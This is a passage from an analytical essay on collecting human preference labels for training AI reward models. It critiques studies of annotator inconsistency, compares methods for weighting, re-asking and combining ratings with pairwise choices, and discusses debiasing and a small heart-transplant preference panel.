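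The shares also depend on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues. When classifying a case, they considered its type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They treat this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it partly reflects their classification rules. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

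Some cases have other possible explanations. One annotator scored an accurate answer about geocaching 89 and then 15. The researchers classified this as a non-attitude because the question was factual, but she might have wanted more detail the second time. People in PRISM also score responses as part of a conversation, so identical text could follow different exchanges. For example, "How can I help you today?" is a good opening but a poor reply to someone who has just explained her problem.

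### How often scores conflict

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for PRISM but 0.7 for PluriHarms, because few prompts in PluriHarms are close matches. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart.

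| Measure | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They conclude that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent, not just a few unreliable ones. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs were not repeats: either the prompt or the response was different. An annotator who gives a good response 80 and a bad response to the same prompt 40 is not being inconsistent.

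This may also explain why PRISM's median is almost three times its pooled rate. A robustness check in the appendix applies the same 0.9 threshold but covers 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% is much closer to that figure than to the pooled rate of 19.9%, so it may come from the larger set. In that set, the rate hardly changes as the prompts become more alike, from 54.0% at a similarity of 0.6 to 54.8% for identical prompts. If people were reacting to small differences in the prompts, identical prompts should produce fewer conflicts. The conflicts more likely arose because people were scoring different responses.

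The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, rated by about 100 people. The researchers themselves judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, the annotator rated the prompt they considered worse more than 15 points higher. (The paper's main text and appendix define agreement differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.)

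The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent. Here 16.7% of 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
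| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The security prompts are the strongest evidence that individual ratings are unstable. Their averages are almost the same, so large shifts in opposite directions must have cancelled out. The reactor prompts are less clear evidence. People rated one version 15 points higher on average, perhaps because it was phrased in terms of ignoring alarms and the other in terms of maximising power output. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording, but some annotators may have thought the second request had a more innocent purpose. The Goldman Sachs ratings were so close to 0 that they had little room to differ.

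### Does filtering change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that conflicting scores don't cancel out. They report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. They also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

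Neither result uses repeated questions. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels that all three agreed on. For each person who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rates prompts within a theme more alike than she rates randomly selected prompts. The ratio would measure consistency if all the prompts in a theme were equally harmful. When they aren't, someone who carefully distinguishes between them gets a higher ratio than someone who rates them all the same.

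The top of the scale could then make stricter annotators look more consistent. Suppose five prompts on one theme get steadily worse. A lenient annotator rates them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. A strict annotator sees the same differences but starts 45 points higher, so she rates the first prompt 85 and the other four 100, the maximum. The variance is 450 for the lenient annotator and 36 for the strict one. If their random sets have equal variance, the lenient annotator looks 12.5 times as inconsistent, although neither has contradicted herself. Dividing by each person's baseline corrects for how widely she spreads her ratings in general, but not for a ceiling that affects some themes more than others. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would need to retest annotators on identical prompts whose average ratings are near the middle of the scale.

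The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the annotators came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts, the simulation covered about 91 prompts. If it covers both counts, the simulation used about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of them. Some flips would also happen by chance on prompts where people are evenly divided, and drawing from random halves of the annotators would show how many.

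If the consistent half of annotators really is stricter, a developer who filters out the other half to reduce noise would be removing the more lenient people, which changes whose values the AI system learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Inattention and noise

A simpler explanation for changed answers is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear items, and that they vary with framing and content. The first point rules out annotators who never pay attention, but not occasional lapses by those who usually do. The second is less persuasive, because a routine greeting is the kind of content a bored annotator would stop reading. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that the annotator who gave a 47 to a reply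 that only repeated the prompt probably hadn't read it carefully.

Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle the inconsistency, for example by extending Bradley-Terry with a reliability parameter for each annotator and an effect for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, not just different amounts of noise. This argument is strong when the problem has to be fixed outside the model. For example, a misunderstood question needs rewriting, and a low reliability estimate can only reduce its weight. They also argue that inconsistent people lean towards leniency, which standard noise models don't account for. That argument depends on the doubtful 13.2-point result, and a model could include a separate strictness parameter for each person.

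Their analysis suggests that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the annotator. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Of the remaining variation, about half was between themes and only about a ninth was between annotators. The themes may differ partly because some have more varied prompts than others. Still, a developer can't screen out inconsistency by recruiting a particular kind of person, and removing the least consistent annotators would leave most of it.

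### Dropping, down-weighting or asking again

Dropping inconsistent annotators is the simplest response, but MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* that choice experiments have no standard for how many failed tests make a person's data unacceptable. They assessed failures, but also grouped people by their choices and looked for patterns consistent with informative data. The checks can also fail good annotators. If someone agrees with herself 80% of the time in the long run, she has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70% on 20 repeats. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* therefore evaluates these checks by comparing their results with a statistical model of each group's preferences.

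Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using clear cases, such as a response that is obviously off-topic, to set the threshold. The designer measures how much attentive people's repeated scores differ on these cases, then sets the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference.

Down-weighting keeps everyone's labels but counts some less. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose which actions they would like a robot to take in 1,800 situations. The researchers repeated 20 situations without telling the participants and recorded how often each person made the same decision about an action both times. They then weighted each person by that rate when averaging the benchmark's results.

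The rate is too generous as a weight. People selected an average of 2.24 of the five actions, so someone who selected the same number at random would agree with herself about half the time. Her answers would contain no information, but she'd still get half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. For choices between two responses, a better weight is

weight = 2 × agreement − 1.

This weight is 0 for random answers and equals (1 − 2e)², where e is the annotator's error rate. That is roughly how much information a label carries when the choice is close. An annotator with 68% agreement gets a weight of 0.36, so nearly three of her labels count as much as one from someone who never errs.

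Both methods can discount the views of people who are uncertain for good reason. Suppose 100 annotators judge whether the tenant's letter should threaten court action. Sixty have firm views, 45 in favour and 15 against. The other 40 see merit on both sides and choose the threat 40% of the time.

| Treatment of the 40 uncertain annotators | Share choosing the threat | Bradley-Terry lead |
|---|---|---|
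| Keep them at full weight | 61% | 0.45 |
| Weight them by their agreement | 74% | 1.05 |
| Drop them | 75% | 1.10 |

The uncertain annotators agree with themselves only 52% of the time, so they get a weight of 0.04, which is almost the same as deleting them. The reward model then learns a much stronger preference for threats than the group has. To avoid this, the developer can calculate each person's weight only from repeats with a clear answer, such as the letter with the wrong deadline. This reduces the weight of careless annotators on every comparison but keeps the full weight of those who are torn only about the threat.

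Asking again requires more answers but preserves the most information. If an annotator's first two answers conflict, the developer can ask a third time and take the majority. When e is 0.20, this reduces the error rate to about 10% and takes an average of 2.3 answers per question, provided her errors are independent. Repetition won't help if she has no preference, because the majority answer will still be random.

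The developer can instead show her the two conflicting answers and ask what changed, as a decision analyst would. She may say she misread the letter the first time, so the second answer stands. She may say she doesn't mind which the tenant gets, and choose "equally able". Or she may say it depends on whether the tenant wants to stay on good terms with her landlord. If several annotators give that last reason, the developer should add the missing fact to the prompt and leave those annotators' weights unchanged.

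## Combining two elicitation methods and resolving their differences

An annotator can answer each question consistently and still contradict herself when the response mode changes. Suppose the tenant could receive letter A, which is short and plain, or letter B, which is 200 words longer. The annotator chooses A when she sees the two together, but rates B higher when she sees them separately. Repeating either question won't resolve the conflict. For such cases, Farquhar advised triangulation, which means measuring the same preference by two or more methods and examining where the results differ.

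### Methods with opposite biases

If both methods are biased toward long letters, they will agree on B, but their agreement will not be evidence that B is better. Analysts therefore prefer to pair methods that they expect to err in opposite directions.

Suppose an annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 when she chooses between responses and 0.5 when she rates them, and the weight she would settle on after reflection lies somewhere in between. In an additive model, the difference between two responses' scores changes linearly with the weight, so a response that wins at both 0.5 and 0.7 wins at every weight between them. The analyst can accept that result and ask the annotator to spend more time only on pairs where the two methods conflict.

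The reasoning fails if her considered weight is 0.8, because both methods then err in the same direction. Nobody can observe that weight directly, so the analyst has to argue from earlier research that the two biases are opposed.

### Showing the person the conflict

When the methods conflict, the analyst shows the person both answers and asks for a revision. For the two letters, the question might be:

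> You chose the shorter letter, but you rated the longer one higher. The tenant can receive only one. Would you change either answer, and why?

The wording doesn't suggest which answer is wrong. If people construct their preferences while answering, the interview helps to build them. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) argues that such work needs a "building code". It describes faults that can occur as people construct a preference and offers guidelines for limiting them.

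*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tried to put the code into practice with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers learned the elicitation tasks and practised them on a familiar decision before applying them to the environmental problem, with encouragement to think deliberately. The resulting weights appeared free of the prominence effect, the extra weight the most important attribute gets in choices.

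Two managers is a very small sample, and the training may have mattered more than the confrontation. Simply reminding people of their answers seems to do little. It didn't stop Lichtenstein and Slovic's 14 students from reversing their preferences, and few of Tversky's respondents wanted to change their choices.

### Truer or only tidier

Even if confronting a person with a contradiction removes it, her revised answer may be no closer to what she values. Someone who knows the analyst will compare her answers can change whichever is easier to change. Answers can also converge without reflection, as probably happened when Brazier and Dolan's participants switched methods.

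A designer can test for this by having the annotator choose, a week later, between new letters that involve the same trade-off between brevity and detail. If her revised answers predict 80% of these choices and her original ones predict 65%, the interview probably brought out a real preference. If both predict 65%, it only made her answers more consistent. A control group should reconsider its answers without seeing the conflict, since a second look may be enough to improve them. The designer should also vary which answer appears first, in case people tend to defend the first or last one they read.

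The right test also depends on what the answers are for. Payne and colleagues distinguish between measuring preferences for design and for prediction. A developer who wants to predict which letter people will vote for on a site like Arena may do better with quick, unrevised choices, because those voters won't have been interviewed either. A developer deciding what the AI system should aim for has more reason to use the revised answers.

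### Ratings and choices for the same responses

Developers often have both ratings and comparisons, but according to Lambert, they commonly train only on the comparisons and keep the ratings as metadata. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset that makes it possible to compare the two, because it adds comparisons to an existing set of ratings. Annotators first rated two responses on five criteria, including helpfulness, using 5-point scales. They then said which response was better, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and explained why. They could mark both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice.

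Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar preferences, averaged and rounded them, and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84 on weighted kappa, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect agreement.

The ratings and choices in the cleaned data agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% came with a gap of 3 or 4 points. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

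Bansal and colleagues found conflicts in more than half of all pairs, partly because they collected the ratings and the choices independently. Each HelpSteer2 annotator, by contrast, chose between two responses she had just rated, and could make her choice match her ratings. The 0.90 therefore probably overstates how well two independent measurements would agree.

The instructions may also have created some of the preferences between equally rated responses, because annotators were told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses. Such a choice can look like a distinction too fine for the rating scale to capture, when the annotator was only following the rule.

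Triangulation can't detect a bias that both methods share. In this dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The ratings had almost the same imbalance, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favoured what they had read last. Comparing the two methods can't distinguish between these explanations, but randomly swapping the order of the responses could.

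### A larger successor

The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many. It contains choices with the same strength labels but no numerical ratings. However, it reuses responses from an earlier project, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators there had written feedback on each response, starting with a statement that it was "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. Those five statements amount to a rating, so a researcher can compare ratings with choices for the same responses.

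Anyone who does so must allow for differences in how people use the scale. In the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual part, which a different vendor handled, they cluster around the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier and produced smaller differences between responses.

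Neither explanation is complete. The first vendor also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels cluster around the middle. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, yet the coding labels cluster around "better". Having both vendors label a few hundred of the same pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the annotators.

### Reward models trained on one answer or both

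HelpSteer2-Preference also reports what each kind of answer contributes to a reward model. The researchers trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | What the model learned from the choices | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | Nothing | 93.0 |
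| Choices only | Which response won | 91.5 |
| Choices only | Which response won, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices | Which response won | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices | Which response won, with strong preferences counting more | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well on their own, as long as the training used the strength of each choice. Early attempts to convert ratings into choices produced weaker models, which suggests that a developer who wants to train on choices should collect them directly.

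Using both kinds of answer gave the highest score, but the evidence is weak. The gain over ratings alone was 0.7 points, and a score of 93% on 2,985 test items has a standard error of about half a point, before allowing for the search over training settings. Choices without strengths slightly lowered the score of the model that had already learned from ratings. The paper's headline figure of 94.1 comes from a further step that extrapolates the last model's weights. The ratings may also have helped mainly by giving the second stage a better starting point, a possibility that Wang and colleagues raise.

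*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-phase setup in which one kind of feedback initialises the reward model and another refines it. The second phase can override what the model learned in the first, but the procedure does not record where the two kinds of feedback disagreed. The survey also describes merging several kinds of feedback, which lets a developer model the disagreement.

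### One reward, two response functions

A joint model assumes that each response has one underlying reward, r, and that each response mode reports it through its own formula. If L is a response's length in hundreds of words, the formulas could be

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ × (r(A) − r(B)) + b₁ × (L(A) − L(B)) − t₁))

P(A rated k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₂ × r(A) + b₂ × L(A) − t₂(k))).

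The scale, s, determines how strongly the reward affects answers in that mode. The bias, b, is the undeserved credit a response gets in that mode for every 100 words. The threshold for choices, t₁, allows for habits such as favouring the second response. Ratings need a separate threshold for each point on the rating scale, because each rating applies to one response alone. Adding 10 to every reward would leave choices unchanged but raise all the ratings.

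Some apparent conflicts between ratings and preferences can come from rating thresholds, even when the annotator is unbiased. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.6 and 1.4, and an annotator gives a 4 to anything between 0.5 and 1.5. She rates both responses 4, but under a logistic choice model with a scale of 1, she will prefer the better one 69% of the time. Many of HelpSteer2's preferences between equally rated responses could have arisen this way.

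A developer has to estimate the thresholds, which can differ from person to person. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that when the thresholds are unknown, ranking items finely takes far more ratings than comparisons. In a joint model, comparisons can provide the fine ranking while ratings show whether either response is any good.

### Why the same items must appear in both modes

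Suppose 100 annotators judge letters A and B in both modes. Sixty choose A, which gives it a lead of 0.41. But 70 rate B higher, and treating those ratings as choices gives B a lead of 0.85. To keep the algebra short, set both scales to 1 and ignore the thresholds. Because A is 200 words shorter,

lead from choices: 0.41 = true lead − 2 × b₁

lead from ratings: −0.85 = true lead − 2 × b₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the true lead:

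1.26 = 2 × (b₂ − b₁), so b₂ − b₁ = 0.63.

Ratings therefore give 0.63 more credit than choices for every 100 words. One pair isn't enough to show that length is the cause, since the letters differ in other ways. The developer needs to collect many pairs in both modes and check whether the gap between the modes grows with the difference in length, as it should if length is the cause.

If the developer had collected choices for one pair and ratings for another, each equation would contain a different true lead, and subtracting the equations would cancel neither. Two explanations would then fit the second pair's ratings perfectly. Either its longer letter is better by 0.85 and ratings have no length bias, or its shorter letter is better by 0.41 and b₂ is 0.63.

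A neural network may still produce an estimate from separate sets of prompts, because it applies what it learns about length in one set to the other. The estimate then depends on the assumption that extra words are worth the same in both sets. That assumption would be poor if the rated prompts asked for explanations and the compared prompts asked for short emails.

Even if people judge every pair in both modes, the developer can learn only the difference between the two biases, because adding 0.1 to both b₁ and b₂, and 0.2 to A's true lead, leaves both equations correct. To find each bias, the developer needs a case where the true value of the extra words is known. The developer could pad letter A with 100 words that repeat what it already says. If the padding raises its ratings but doesn't make people more likely to choose it, the error is in the ratings. The result may not fully apply to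 letter B, whose extra words might be useful.

### Deciding which deviations are errors

Decision analysts have corrected answers with a model of human error before. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) addressed the conflict between the certainty-equivalence and probability-equivalence methods. Analysts had traditionally used expected utility both to recommend decisions and to interpret people's answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues kept it for the recommendations but interpreted the answers with prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. In their experiment, this correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. They recommend using corrected utilities when analysts can't hold an interactive session to deal with the biases.

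The earlier gamble over the tenant's summary shows how large such a correction can be. The annotator was indifferent between the summary and a 70% chance of the correct letter, with the wrong letter otherwise, which gave the summary a utility of 0.7. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If hers is the summary, the correct letter is a gain and the wrong one a loss. With typical values from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments of 1992, she treats the 70% chance of a gain as 0.53 and the 30% chance of a loss as 0.33, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If u is the summary's utility, indifference means that

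0.53 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.33 × u,

so u is about 0.42. The developer would now conclude that replacing the summary with the correct letter is worth more than replacing the wrong letter with the summary, the opposite of what the uncorrected answer implied.

The correction treats the extra weight on losses as a mistake, but the annotator may think that giving a tenant bad advice is worse than failing to give the best advice, and that a chatbot should respect the difference. If so, the correction removes one of her values from the figure. The typical values used in the correction may also be wrong for her, since they come from other people's choices about money. Even if the two methods agree after correction, both may give the wrong number.

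AI developers make the same kind of decision when they clean data. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score videos of robots, and answers to questions about the videos, from 1 to 5, and also compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of comparisons, the winner had the lower score. The researchers kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to remove every reversal. In their example, the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, but the items' scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are reversed, so both become 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

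This eliminates reversals by construction, but the two middle items now have equal scores even though the comparison had a winner. The researchers prove that rewriting the scores improves them, but the proof assumes the comparisons give the correct order. They trust the comparisons because these matched human experts' rankings better than the scores did. That is reasonable evidence for robot videos. For chatbot responses, where a confident tone can sway pairwise choices more than separate scores, the same rule could replace good scores with biased ones.

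### One conflict, three treatments

Whether letter A or letter B is preferred depends on how conflicting answers are treated. Of the 100 annotators, 30 chose A and rated it higher, 40 chose B and rated it higher, and 30 chose A but rated B higher. A therefore leads 60 to 40 on choices but trails 30 to 70 on ratings.

Averaging the two leads gives (0.41 − 0.85)/2 = −0.22, so B wins narrowly. The average is correct only if the two modes have equal and opposite biases, and it hides that they conflicted.

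If other pairs confirm the difference of 0.63 per 100 words, the developer can model the whole conflict as an effect of length. A then leads by 0.41 if the developer treats the choices as unbiased, but B leads by 0.85 if the developer trusts the ratings instead.

The third option is to ask the 30 people who contradicted themselves to resolve the contradiction. Suppose 21 stand by their choice of A because the tenant needs something to send today, 6 switch to B because it explains her rights, and 3 decide that the letters are equally useful. If each tie counts as half a vote, A now has 52.5 votes and B has 47.5. A leads by 0.10.

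| Treatment | A's lead | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Average the leads | −0.22 | The biases are equal and opposite |
| Model, with choices as the standard | 0.41 | Choices give no undeserved credit or penalty for length |
| Model, with ratings as the standard | −0.85 | Ratings give no undeserved credit or penalty for length |
| Ask again | 0.10 | The revised answers are truer, not just tidier |

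Asking again takes 30 conversations for a single pair, so a developer can't do it for a whole dataset. But the conversations can supply the true lead, which the model lacks. If that lead is 0.10, the two equations give a b₁ of about −0.16 and a b₂ of about 0.48, so length counts slightly against a response in choices and more strongly in its favour in ratings. One pair is too few to rely on, but interviews about a few hundred randomly selected conflicts would give usable estimates, which the developer could apply to similar pairs that nobody has discussed.

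## Running these practices with thousands of annotators

Decision analysts developed their interviews for a single client who could spare an afternoon. Someone who needs 10,000 labels has to know what makes those interviews effective and how much of that they can pay for.

### What an interview has that annotation lacks

When a client hesitates, an analyst can rephrase the question or ask for a reason. An annotator working alone has nobody to do this. Giving each of several thousand annotators a facilitator would cost more than the labels are worth, but a developer can pay for one to work with twenty or thirty people. Software can help by flagging conflicting answers, but it can't determine whether the annotator misread a letter or changed her mind.

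Annotators' time is easier to buy, within limits. Lambert explains that developers want labels on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, and that data often becomes stale if it can't go straight into training. A programme can pay an annotator to spend ten minutes on a pair of responses, but it can't wait months for her to think it over.

The developer can also pay for knowledge by hiring a housing lawyer, though Lambert reports that buyers have to schedule high-demand work such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Letting annotators revise their answers costs even less, since it takes only a button that reopens an earlier answer and software that saves both versions. But an annotator who earns a fixed sum per item has little reason to use the button.

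A stake in the outcome is the hardest thing to give annotators, because they are choosing for someone else. Pay doesn't create that stake, and bonuses have to be tied to some standard, usually agreement with an answer key or with other annotators. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the bonus had no clear effect even though the task had known answers. The closest substitute is to recruit people who face the problem themselves, such as tenants disputing a deposit.

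### Warnings, training and changed procedures

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) sorts the biases that can distort an analysis by how hard they are to correct. Nine are easy. For example, people sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, but most accept the correction once they see the logic. Twelve others tend to persist despite logic and training, as do five motivational biases, in which a person's wishes influence her judgement. The twelve include anchoring, range insensitivity, the splitting bias and the different answers people give about gains and losses.

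Most of the biases that are easy to correct are mistakes about probability, which annotators seldom have to judge. The biases most likely to affect preference labels are nearly all hard to correct. Someone who has made a mistake about probability can recognise the right answer when she sees it, but there is no such answer to show an annotator who has given tone too much weight.

Most remedies for hard biases change the procedure. Analysts remove anchors or supply several opposing ones, and they have people compare swings instead of asking how important each objective is. They also have people rank objectives before weighting them, because people otherwise tend to give every objective a similar weight. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt admit that researchers had tested few of these practices in controlled experiments. Much of the list is therefore advice from experienced analysts.

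A later experiment supports two of the remedies. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) tested 320 people with midvalue splitting, in which the analyst proposes a level of some attribute and the person adjusts it until its value is halfway between those of the worst and best levels. The proposed level, or anchor, affected people's value curves and the overall scores of the options. Omitting the anchor reduced the effect, and so did adding a counter-anchor in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues warn that an implausible counter-anchor can make people overcorrect and that repeated use can tire them. Omitting the anchor is simpler for a large pool of annotators.

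Warnings and training still have some use. Sun and colleagues cite research in which forewarning people, or paying them for correct answers, reduced the influence of anchors they had thought of themselves. No change to the screen can remove those anchors. *Debiasing Decisions* reports that a single computer game or video produced large and lasting reductions in six biases. But the researchers chose biases that matter in intelligence analysis, and a similar video might not stop an annotator from favouring the first letter she reads.

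In a review for management researchers, Barbara Fasolo and her co-authors distinguish debiasing from choice architecture, which changes how the options are presented. The distinction matters more as the number of annotators grows, because a developer changes a form once but has to repeat debiasing training for every new annotator.

Designers can also leave the biases alone and arrange for them to cancel. *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) describes procedures designed to prevent separate biases from accumulating in favour of one option. Suppose people give 10 extra points to whichever criterion a question names first. If every question names accuracy first, accuracy gets all the extra points, but if half name tone first, the two criteria gain equally. According to the same researchers' slides, *A Systemic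 Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, they evaluated the techniques by computation, without real decision makers, so the results depend on people's biases behaving as the calculations assume.

With a large pool, a developer can give different versions of a question to different annotators. An analyst with only one client has to ask the same person both versions, and she may remember her first answer.

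### How developers check quality now

According to Lambert, a smaller data contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The developer and the vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing the goals and improving the method, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta went through 14 stages of collection for Llama 2. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

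The developer calibrates by keeping what raises the model's scores, whereas the analyst asks whether the answers reflect what the client values. These standards can conflict. If the evaluation consists of quick pairwise votes that favour a confident tone, the model's scores will rise when annotators favour that tone too, and the developer may change the instructions to get more such labels.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 team, which collected a written reason for each choice, published more about its checks than most teams. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and his account doesn't cover how vendors test recruits, what they pay, how they audit labels or when they convene experts. The default terms of data contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. Without revealing any prompts, a developer could still report how many people did the labelling, what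 they earned, how often they gave the same answer when shown the same comparison again, and what share of the labels it discarded.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) give an example of more careful elicitation from a panel in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. The body that runs organ allocation in the United States has asked the public which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more for ranking patients. That question leaves out the range each attribute covers, and it asks people to design the ranking rule as well as say what they want from it. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare results for the whole transplant system, such as years of life gained per donor heart and deaths on the waiting list. The screen showed both options,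 the difference between them on six measures, and a "too close to call" button.

To choose each question, the software tracked every combination of weights that could explain the answers so far. It then asked about a pair that would split these combinations near their centre, so that either answer ruled out a large share of them. If 30 questions didn't settle the weights, the software switched to a slower procedure that was certain to finish. The mathematical guarantee assumes error-free answers. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined method had 30% less error than a competing method that needed about as many questions.

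Of the 48 people who started, 26 finished. They each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8, and then 10 more that tested the result. The other 22 left after about eight questions, and the researchers excluded them.

| Measure | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
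| Transplants within a year of listing | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Miles a heart travels (fewer is better) | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Dividing these weights by the stated ranges gives the value of one unit of each benefit. A year of life gained is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022, and a percentage point of waiting-list survival is worth 0.28/50, or 0.0056. On average, the panel would give up nearly four points of survival for one more year per heart. But people's weights differed widely, and the standard errors of the two largest means are about 0.03 and 0.04, so 26 people are too few to establish that the panel's wider community would rank life years above survival.

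People's weights predicted 75.8% of their test answers, or 80.0% when the researchers left out "too close to call" answers. Most misses were near-ties. When Zilberstein and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.1 of the model's prediction, accuracy rose to 91.2%. Because the test pairs were new, the results can't show whether the remaining errors came from the weights or from people answering inconsistently, but repeating a few pairs would show which.

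Thirteen people in the study also explained at least one answer in writing. The weights predicted 82.3% of their test answers, which implies about 69% for the other thirteen. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations were more engaged. But explaining was optional, so it may have identified careful people without making anyone more careful. AI models given the explanations as well as the choices did no better than the weights. The best predicted 79.2% of the answers, about four fewer out of 130.

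The panel was not representative of the people transplant policy affects. The researchers recruited from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates. They then used the average weights to design an allocation policy, which achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current rules. A rule that maximised only years of life reached 92%, so for this purpose the precise weights on the other measures added little to knowing that life years mattered a great deal.

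### A panel and a pool

To elicit preferences carefully at low cost, a developer can have a small panel answer slowly and a large pool answer quickly, with both judging some of the same pairs. Panel members choose between the responses, rate each one separately, reconsider if their choice and ratings conflict, and judge some pairs again weeks later. They can also set the rubric's swing weights.

For contested questions, the panel could follow a procedure that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe from a study of nuclear power risks. Experts exchanged views, worked separately, and met again to discuss their approaches but not their numbers. Each expert then gave estimates, saw how the others' estimates differed, and could revise. The analysts averaged the results without requiring a consensus. This procedure keeps genuine disagreement in the data and limits polarisation, in which a group's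 discussion moves its members towards a more extreme view.

The shared pairs show how the pool's labels differ from the panel's. Suppose there are 300, and one letter in each sounds more confident. The pool picks that letter in 60% of pairs and the panel in 52%, which implies leads of 0.41 and 0.08. If the panel is right, the pool gives about 0.33 too much credit for confidence. The developer can subtract 0.33 from the confident letter's lead in thousands of similar pairs that the panel never saw.

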